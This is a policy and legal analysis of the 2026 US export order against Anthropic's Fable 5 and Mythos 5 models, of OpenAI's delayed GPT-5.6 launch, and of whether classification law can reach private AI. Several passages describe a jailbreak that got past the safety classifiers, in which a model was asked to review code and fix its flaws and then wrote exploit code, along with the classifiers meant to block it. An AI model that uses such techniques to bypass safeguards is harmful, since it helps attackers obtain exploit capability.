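On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of one new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the most important of these, a set of classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately made them block many harmless requests as well, so that a user who got past them would often reach only harmless material.

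Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic says it warned at the launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

According to the White House, officials had threatened export controls shortly before the launch, after learning that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), however, a source close to Anthropic says the case involved a global telecoms company and that Anthropic withdrew the company's access without needing a threat. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary to warn that users could jailbreak the new models. Amazon was a Glasswing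 partner and sold Anthropic's models through its cloud service.

At 1 p.m. the next day, officials told Anthropic to withdraw the models within 90 minutes or face licensing restrictions, according to a source in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. At 5:21 p.m. the company received an is-informed letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for specified exports, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026).

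Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He relied on a reading of export law that both Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treat as novel.

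American citizens could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Defense One (2026) reported that even some NSA analysts learned they would lose Mythos, although the agency may have kept earlier versions under prior arrangements.

The government and the company disagree about how serious the danger was and about who failed to cooperate. An official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the administration sent the letter only after failing to get Anthropic to pause the release. Another source, familiar with the administration's thinking, said the company at first dismissed Amazon's finding as "not a real issue". The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve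 the matter.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said such evaluations were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the department. He added that an is-informed letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and this one had not gone through an interagency review.

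Anthropic says the government had approved Fable 5 before the launch and then gave the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. As the company understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. When Anthropic tried the same task on its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, they found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do this too. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers would have to stop launching new models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. They included people at Nvidia, which had its own interest in access as a Glasswing partner.

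Anthropic has the better argument about the specific jailbreak. It named several models that could do the same thing, while Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary and Kessler gave no technical details. But Anthropic's tests covered only what Amazon's researchers had extracted. Officials may have worried about what a better technique would extract from the same model, and Anthropic expected such a technique to appear.

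CAISI's opinion makes the order harder to understand. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards in place before and after the order and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the body Kessler named as the government's assessor thought highly of safeguards the government had treated as inadequate. Both judgments can hold only if officials believed that even very strong safeguards were not enough for a model like this one.

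Bad relations between Anthropic and the government may have contributed. One source told Axios that if perfect protection was impossible, the solution might be for Anthropic to change its attitude. The company's publicity did not help either. Kahn quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a firm that keeps describing its product as a weapon will eventually persuade the government that it is one.

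Lutnick eased the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and to their foreign employees, and he let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his warning that he could change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the order, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. This makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model, because they could choose the users of Mythos 5 but could not vet every member of the public who might use Fable 5.

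On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. He explained publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). "Alignment" here could mean protection against hackers or something much wider.

Lutnick's letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists. The company would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement went further:

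- Government evaluators would get early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside them.
- Officials would hear quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and would receive the company's threat reports before publication.
- Anthropic would set up teams for shared government priorities and provide a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research.
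- The company would help to develop a voluntary security standard for all leading developers.

It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but the classifier also blocks more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Under the settlement, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement on Anthropic if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that he set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

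### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. The White House's cyber and science offices asked it to release the model first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before an American model's launch. A source said the request was made because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. On 24 June, Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to make sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

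OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies on 26 June, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. It is unclear who chose them. Axios' source said the government had approved the partners, while OpenAI said only that it had told officials which companies were taking part. If officials could reject a company, they were deciding which businesses got an advantage over their competitors.

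Fortune (2026) contrasts the order Anthropic received with OpenAI's delay, which OpenAI described as voluntary. But Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without prior approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Altman had just seen the Commerce Department take a competitor's best products off the market, so refusing to delay would have carried a serious risk of the same treatment.

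OpenAI objected publicly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. The company had accepted a short delay because it considered this the best route to a wide release. Its own tests suggested that the danger was limited. Sol, the strongest version, found bugs in the browsers Chromium and Firefox but did not turn them into a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

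The Commerce Department approved the wider release of GPT-5.6 after further testing, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, and OpenAI launched the model on 9 July. Altman had told employees to expect a delay of a couple of weeks, so the government did not disrupt his schedule. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), he says the company made "many changes" after talks with officials. That statement is too general for outsiders to judge whether the delay made the model safer.

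These reviews delayed American labs but not their Chinese competitors. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) mentions two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If those results are right, the delay kept little from the Chinese state and would have been more useful for finding weaknesses in GPT-5.6's safeguards before criminals could exploit them.

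### Reviews of unreleased models

In August, Defense One (2026) quoted Kosiba, an NSA official, on the agency's many conversations with leading AI companies. He did not say whether any company had let the agency use an unreleased model. On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them. He also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared this to a secret system of regulation.

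VandeHei does not name the models or their developers, and he gives no dates or reasons. "Several" may include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, which could leave few hidden cases. A rejection might mean anything from a permanent ban to a request for better safeguards. His claim is plausible, since Anthropic had by then promised officials early access to its models, but it is not enough to show how often the government blocks a launch or why.

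He reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that might help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Wheatley (2026) adds in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that the NSA was considering tighter restrictions.

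Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the research and use it to break encryption. The NSA might also want to use it, since breaking codes is part of its work. But the agency publicly warned companies to upgrade their encryption, and did so sooner than the labs expected. Each upgrade makes the research less useful for breaking codes, so the warning suggests that defence mattered more to the agency in this case.

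### Misuse, foreign access and state advantage

In the public cases, officials worried mainly about hackers and foreign intelligence services, and they let the models go on sale after more testing and better safeguards. A state that wants a capability for itself is harder to satisfy, because it objects to anyone else having it, even if they use it responsibly, and it would gain little from a delay of 13 or 18 days. These cases show how quickly a government can interrupt a launch, but not whether a lab would give up a product for years so that an intelligence agency could be its only user.

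There are some signs that officials wanted an advantage as well as protection. In April they were reportedly worried about the government's share of Anthropic's computing power. The settlement of 30 June then gave them early access to future models and computing power for their own research. Neither benefit was exclusive, but the government ended June with better access to Anthropic's work than it had before the dispute.

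The order cut off the NSA's own analysts from Mythos, which suggests that the agency was not trying to reserve the model for itself. This is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the Commerce Department issued the order without an interagency review, so the NSA may have had no chance to object.

The public cases are also an unrepresentative sample. When a company withdraws a product, it has to tell its customers something, and journalists soon find out, but no customers will complain about a model that officials stop before anyone has heard of it. If the government kept a capability for its own use, that case would therefore most likely be among the unnamed models in VandeHei's report, and the reasons for holding those models back are not public.

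Both companies' independence also mattered. Anthropic could turn down the first request to pause because it had other customers and investors, although it refused only until the letter arrived. A lab that relied on the state for most of its money would have had more to lose by refusing. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for giving the government early access, which President Trump set out in an executive order on 2 June.

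## Whether classification can reach privately developed AI

The US government usually keeps a capability secret by classifying it, but the Commerce Department used export law to stop Anthropic's models in June 2026. Officials cannot normally classify information that a company has developed with its own money. Congress made one large exception, for nuclear information. The government can also impose a secrecy order on a private inventor, but only if the inventor has applied for a patent.

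| Legal route | What brings information under it | What it forbids | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification order | A link to the government through ownership, control or production | Giving it to people without clearance and an official need | Purely private work |
| Restricted Data | Nuclear subject matter, whoever creates it | Disclosure that could injure the United States | Other subjects, including most of AI |
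| Export controls | The export of a controlled item or technology | Supplying foreigners without a licence | Use by Americans, and perhaps remote use by anyone |
| Secrecy agreement | A signature, usually in return for clearance | Publishing without official review | People who have not signed |

### What the classification order covers

Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets the general rules. An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

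1. The official has authority to classify.
2. The government owns the information, controls it, produced it, or had someone else produce it.
3. It belongs to one of eight categories.
4. The official can identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

The eight categories in condition 3 include cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. A model that can break into foreign networks fits several of these categories, and an official could easily describe the damage. Condition 2 therefore matters most for a private lab.

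The federal security rules for cleared contractors provide a practical test for condition 2. Officials can classify something a contractor developed outside a classified contract only if it contains classified information the contractor had already received, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it.

If a lab trains a model with investors' money and sells the Defense Department a subscription, officials cannot classify the weights, because the department has no more claim to them than any other subscriber. If the department then pays the lab to adapt the model for attacking foreign networks, officials can classify the adapted version, since the lab produces it for the government. They could probably also classify a model that the lab had trained at its own expense on secret intelligence reports. The order extends classification to anything that restates secret information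 in a new form, and a trained model can repeat parts of its training data.

Grants can have a similar effect. A contractor or grantee who creates something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A lab that wants to keep its commercial models outside the order therefore has good reason to use separate staff, data and accounts for its government work.

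The word "control" is less clear, and the current order does not define it. In a 1995 order, the White House defined control as the authority of the agency that originates information to regulate access to it. An official might argue that the government controls a model once it can forbid the model's export, but under the 1995 definition, regulating a company's product would not be enough, because no agency originated it. Officials would have a better argument if a contract let an agency decide who may use the model.

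The government can always classify what it learns for itself. In its executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House told several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The government owns the results of these tests, even for models it does not own. Officials could therefore know that a commercially available model has a dangerous capability but be unable to tell its developer how they found it, because the developer lacks clearance. The developer would remain free to discover the same capability independently and announce it.

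Several provisions of the 2009 order favour openness. Officials should leave information unclassified if they have significant doubts about the need to classify it, and they may not classify it to restrain competition. Classification normally ends after ten years and, with few exceptions, within 25. But a lab can't sue to enforce these provisions, because the order creates no rights against the government. People authorised to hold the information can challenge its classification inside the agency and then before an interagency panel.

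A president could remove condition 2 by signing a new order. Officials could then classify a private lab's work, but the change would not create a penalty for ignoring the classification. The existing order provides for sanctions, such as suspension or loss of access, against government employees, contractors, licensees and grantees. Congress would have to pass a law before the government could punish a company outside those groups, and the law would have to survive a free-speech challenge.

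### Basic research and the 1985 directive

Officials may not classify basic scientific research unless it is clearly related to national security. President Reagan gave academic scientists a broader assurance in 1985 when he signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985). Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security does require control, officials are to use classification rather than a vaguer restriction.

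Academics were relieved, but an article from the time, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, found a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. The directive also allows restrictions that Congress has enacted, including export controls. Export regulations themselves exclude fundamental research that scientists intend to publish.

Few of a leading AI lab's secrets qualify as fundamental research, which the directive defines as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The directive expressly contrasts it with proprietary research and industrial development. The definition clearly covers a new training method that a university team describes in a journal, but not a training recipe that a company keeps from competitors.

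A lab that takes public money and keeps trade secrets has the least protection from classification. Its government ties may bring its work under the classification order, and its commercial secrecy excludes that work from NSDD-189. Publishing more would strengthen its claim to be doing fundamental research, but would also reveal its methods to competitors.

### Restricted Data and the SILEX case

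Congress set a different default for nuclear technology. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data means all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. Information remains in the category until the government removes it. The 2009 classification order does not change these rules.

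The definition of Restricted Data depends on the subject of the information, regardless of who owns it or paid for it. A physicist who works out part of a nuclear bomb design at home has created a secret before any official has seen it, which is why people call such information "born secret". Anyone who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States can go to prison for life. The government can also ask a court to block a disclosure before it happens.

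The Energy Department has used this power over privately generated information in one publicly known case, that of SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers that the Australian company Silex Systems developed during the 1990s. A laser of the right wavelength affects only molecules containing uranium-235, the isotope reactors need, so equipment can separate them from the uranium-238 that makes up more than 99% of natural uranium. If the method works at scale, a SILEX plant might be smaller and cheaper than a centrifuge plant, which would help both a power company and a government trying to hide a weapons programme.

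In 1996 Silex licensed the technology to the United States Enrichment Corporation, which the US government owned at the time and later privatised. Australia and the United States signed an agreement to protect the technology in 1999. In June 2001 the Energy Department announced that parts of the process were Restricted Data.

Commercial work continued under secrecy. The American licensee left in 2003 to concentrate on centrifuges, and General Electric took over the licence in 2006 with the US government's approval. The Canadian uranium company Cameco joined General Electric's venture in 2008. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a commercial plant in North Carolina, but the venture never built it. General Electric and its partner Hitachi later withdrew, and Silex and Cameco took over the venture in 2021. The venture completed a large demonstration in October 2025, 24 years after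 the classification decision, but still had no commercial plant.

Secrecy probably does not explain most of that delay. Demand for enriched uranium fell after the Fukushima accident of 2011, which gave General Electric a business reason not to build. Classification may still have made the project slower and more expensive. Silex could work only with partners acceptable to two governments, and shareholders in a listed company could not examine the technology they were paying for. The size of the effect is unknown because there is no unclassified version of SILEX for comparison.

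The case shows that a government can classify a private technology and let its owners develop it for sale. It is less useful as a precedent for forcing secrecy on an unwilling company, because Silex wanted American money and market access, and its own government had agreed to protect the technology. The product also made secrecy easier, because a power company can buy enriched uranium without learning how the lasers work.

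### Export law as a substitute for classification

Export controls do not require government ownership, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could apply them to models that Anthropic had developed privately. The controls restrict who can receive an item but leave Americans free to use and discuss it. The June order also stopped American customers from using the models, but only because Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign.

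Lutnick gave two legal grounds for the order, according to Mayer Brown. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an export carries an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

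According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had already been using is-informed letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a broader rule. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world, a category that excludes lawful permanent residents of the United States. The regulation on military intelligence concerns specified countries, so it is hard to see how it could justify cutting off a hospital in Canada.

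The more difficult question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When an engineer in London asks Fable 5 to check some code, a question travels to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back, while the weights stay where they are. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might be trying to control:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest example of a controllable technology. Ordinary customers never receive them, however, so this control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including people who might be needed to repair the safeguards.
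- **Dangerous outputs.** The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberattack might qualify.
- **Any use of the running model.** This is the broadest theory and the one that best fits the order, but it has the weakest support in earlier practice.

The Commerce Department's guidance contradicts the theory that any use is an export. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which officials said that remote use of software is not an export if the provider does not transfer the technology or source code. All three were still on the department's website in June 2026. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that members did not think it already had that power.

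The government could answer that a customer can extract the technology through distillation, which involves collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. The Harvard Law Review counters by comparing this to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can work back from object code to something like the original source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The comparison is good legal evidence but does little to answer the security concern. Anthropic has accused foreign labs of copying its models' abilities through distillation.

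The theory about dangerous outputs avoids this problem, because the customer does receive an answer. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular outputs or the controlled items those outputs would help someone build. It also applied to answers the models had not yet produced.

The order also had procedural weaknesses. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked whether the department had carried out the interagency and public notice process required before it treats something as an emerging technology. The question is reasonable, because Kessler later admitted that the order had no interagency review.

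Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington, raising some of these objections and claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, as quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the export control and emergency powers statutes and violated the law on how agencies make decisions.

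Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court never ruled on whether using a model remotely is an export. A future customer who sued would face the same problem, since the government can withdraw an order before a judge decides. The 2018 Act also exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary judicial review of federal agencies. A challenger may have to show that officials exceeded their statutory power or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that they gave poor reasons.

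In November 2026 the Commerce Department took a more conventional approach to remote use. Its Bureau of Industry and Security announced new controls on the chips and servers inside data centres (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule controls chip shipments, so officials do not need to treat each question and answer as an export.

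The same rule removed the only general export control on model weights. The Biden administration had introduced that control in January 2025 for unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the framework in May 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the formal repeal to 19 November 2026. The department can still send another letter to a single company. Mayer Brown suggests it could instead publish technical criteria in a temporary control category, so that every developer would at least know in advance what worries officials.

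### What free speech protects

Even a clearly worded statute must satisfy the First Amendment, which makes judges very reluctant to let the government stop a publication in advance. The main test for Restricted Data came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had used public sources and interviews. In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren temporarily prohibited publication. He accepted the government's claim that the article contained Restricted Data and thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine might contribute to nuclear war.

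The prohibition lasted about six months. A Wisconsin newspaper then published a letter with much of the same information, and the government abandoned the case before an appeals court could rule. *The Progressive* printed the article in November. The case shows that one trial judge was willing to enforce the Atomic Energy Act against private speech when he feared a catastrophe, but it settled little for other courts. It also shows that an order against one magazine may not contain the information.

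*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* concerned an encryption program called Snuffle. Daniel Bernstein wrote it as a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it. Officials told him he needed an export licence. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled in his favour by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion without firm deadlines or adequate judicial review.

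That opinion is not binding precedent either. The appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the court could issue a new decision. The panel had also limited its reasoning to source code that people read and write to communicate, and did not declare that all software is speech.

The reasoning in *Bernstein* most strongly supports an AI lab's publication of research papers and readable training code. Published weights are harder to defend as expression because, although researchers study them, nobody can understand an idea by reading billions of numbers. Selling access to a closed model looks more like providing a service. Customers might claim a right to receive the model's answers. Legion raised a related argument by describing the models and their outputs as informational materials, but no judge ruled on that either.

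A lab can also lose some of its freedom to publish by agreement. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had signed a promise to submit his writing to the agency for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court decided that he had to surrender the profits of a book he published without that review, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. AI lab employees who accept clearances make similar promises, so a lab that moves its best researchers onto classified projects may need official approval for papers it could once have published freely.

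It is hard to predict how strictly judges would examine a claim that a model threatens national security. In August 2026 a federal judge found the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic illegal and baseless (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In September a divided appeals panel in Washington reached the opposite result, finding that national security concerns justified excluding the company's models from the Pentagon's supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). These disputes were about what the government may refuse to buy. An order to stop selling to everyone else would interfere much more with the company and might meet more resistance.

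### A skill that officials cannot cut out of the model

Suppose the government pays for part of a general model's training, so that condition 2 of the classification order no longer protects it. The model writes contracts, answers medical questions and finds software flaws, but officials worry only about its ability to find flaws.

Officials can mark the secret paragraphs in a document and release the others. The classification order requires this marking and recommends putting a small amount of secret material in a separate addendum. Developers have no reliable way to separate the secret parts of a model's weights from the rest. A model finds software flaws using the same knowledge of code that lets it write and repair programs, so training away its ability to find flaws may damage those other abilities.

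If officials classified the whole model and treated every use as access to secret information, ordinary sales would end. Each user would need a clearance and a "need-to-know", which the order defines as a need for the information to perform or assist in a governmental function. A bank that wants to secure its own website would not meet that definition. The lab could still sell to agencies and their contractors, but it would lose its income from other customers, including those who use the model for help with contracts or medical questions.

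Officials might classify only the weights and training methods and let the lab sell the model's answers, as the Energy Department allowed for uranium made with a secret process. The lab would need cleared staff and secure data centres but could keep its customers. This would prevent some theft, which both officials and the lab want. It wouldn't hide the capability from customers, who would receive the list of flaws the model finds and could collect more answers to train a competing model, whereas buying enriched uranium doesn't give the customer any ability to enrich it.

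A filter can withhold some outputs. In August 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, announced a classifier that separated worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. Nuclear weapons suit this method because few customers need detailed help with weapon design and government specialists know which details are dangerous. If a model produced a secret weapon design, that answer could be Restricted Data even though the model was not.

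Cybersecurity is much harder to filter. If 1,000 people ask a model to find the flaws in a widely used program, and five of them plan an attack, the useful answer is the same list of flaws for everyone. A filter based only on the questions must either allow the five attackers' requests or refuse the other 995. The attackers differ in who they are and what they will do with the answer, so an approved customer list like the one Lutnick used for Mythos 5 suits this danger better than classification does.

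### An AI version of Restricted Data

Congress could remove the ownership problem by declaring some AI information secret from the moment it exists. The investor Marc Andreessen said in December 2024 that Biden administration officials had raised a similar idea in a meeting, telling him that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same with the mathematics behind AI. Andreessen opposed that administration's AI policy, and his recollection of a private conversation is weak evidence that officials had a plan.

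Later proposals borrowed other parts of the nuclear system. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would put the Energy Department in charge of testing advanced models. A developer that deployed such a model without taking part in the testing would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill would give officials access to a private lab's code and weights, but it would not make everything the lab discovers secret.

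The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 under which an international body could restrict or prohibit whole lines of AI research. Like Restricted Data, the treaty would control a subject regardless of who works on it. But the institute wants every country to stop such research, while a government that hides a strategic capability wants to keep its lead.

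A true equivalent would need a definition that lets researchers tell in advance whether their work would break the law. Training compute is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger. After one of the tenfold efficiency gains that Harris and Harris described, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take only 10²⁵ and fall below a legal threshold set at the older figure.

Defining the secret by what a model can do would be more accurate, but people could break the law without knowing it. Someone designing a bomb knows what they are making, while a lab may discover only after training that its model can hack into banks. By then hundreds of employees, some of them foreign, may have used it. Congress could allow a period for testing and reporting before penalties applied. It could also license commercial use, much as access permits let civilian companies work with Restricted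 Data.

The law would also have to provide a way to end secrecy. Nuclear information stays restricted until officials act, which does relatively little harm when only a few companies want to use it. With AI, a competitor may offer the same capability within months. Congress could end the secrecy automatically once a comparable foreign model was on sale, but officials and labs would argue about what counts as comparable. According to Anthropic, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could already find the flaws at issue in June 2026, so such a rule might have ended the secrecy around that capability immediately.

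## Whether secrecy keeps a discovery from others

Legal power to hide a capability is useful to a state only while its rivals lack it. They may steal it or discover it independently. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them, offers some of the best evidence on how long independent discovery takes, because historians know when intelligence agencies made several discoveries and when academics repeated them. Cryptography is also the field in which the US government asked AI labs to stop work in 2026.

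### Britain's lead in public-key cryptography

Two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages once had to share a secret key beforehand, for example by courier. With public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and keeps a second key secret to decrypt it. Online banking and shopping depend on this method.

James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed public-key cryptography in a secret paper in January 1970 but had no practical way to do it. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks heard about the problem and solved it in an evening. Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, then found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. American academics later made all three discoveries without knowing about the British work.

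| Discovery | In secret at GCHQ | In public | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, November 1976 | Almost 7 years |
| A practical method, now called RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, April 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 to 3 years |

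GCHQ considered the methods too demanding for the computers of the day and made little use of this lead. It kept its work secret until December 1997, although the public discoveries two decades earlier had left it almost nothing to protect.

Secrecy may also have slowed GCHQ. Almost four years passed between Ellis's proposal and Cocks's solution, probably because few people knew there was a problem to solve. In open research, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had a working method about five months after Diffie and Hellman's paper appeared.

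In a second case, secrecy gave a longer and more useful lead. In 1974, IBM researchers designing the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard discovered a powerful general method for attacking ciphers. IBM kept it secret after discussions with the NSA, the American counterpart of GCHQ. Eli Biham and Shamir published the same method around 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed in 1994 that the company had discovered it earlier. IBM had used the method to strengthen its cipher, and customers did not need to understand the attack to be safe from it, so the company could deploy the product and keep the secret.

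These leads of 3 and 16 years date from a time when few people outside intelligence agencies studied cryptography. The field is now much larger, and an AI lab can put many copies of a model to work on one problem, so leads today would probably be shorter.

### Secrecy orders, voluntary review and export controls

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, staff at the US patent office screen applications and show potentially sensitive ones to defence and intelligence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. The order blocks the patent and forbids the inventor from disclosing the invention. It lasts up to a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who deliberately breaks the order risks two years in prison, a fine and the loss of the patent. Inventors can appeal to the Commerce Secretary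 and claim compensation.

Secrecy orders accumulate because agencies keep renewing old ones. At the end of September 2022, 6,057 were in force, according to patent office figures published by the Federation of American Scientists. Many cover inventions that the government paid for.

The Act has two large gaps. A lab that keeps a training method as a trade secret never files the application that officials would screen. A secrecy order also does not stop someone else, particularly abroad, from making the same invention and publishing it. The team behind RSA avoided a secrecy order by accident of timing, because the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied for the patent in December 1977, months after *Scientific American* had described the method.

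In April 1978 the US government placed secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on a cheap voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, hoped to sell with his partners. Both men told the press. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. Neither order would have preserved secrecy for long, because academic cryptographers were already publishing freely.

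The NSA then tried persuasion. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group, which in 1981 recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes but not require them. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented.

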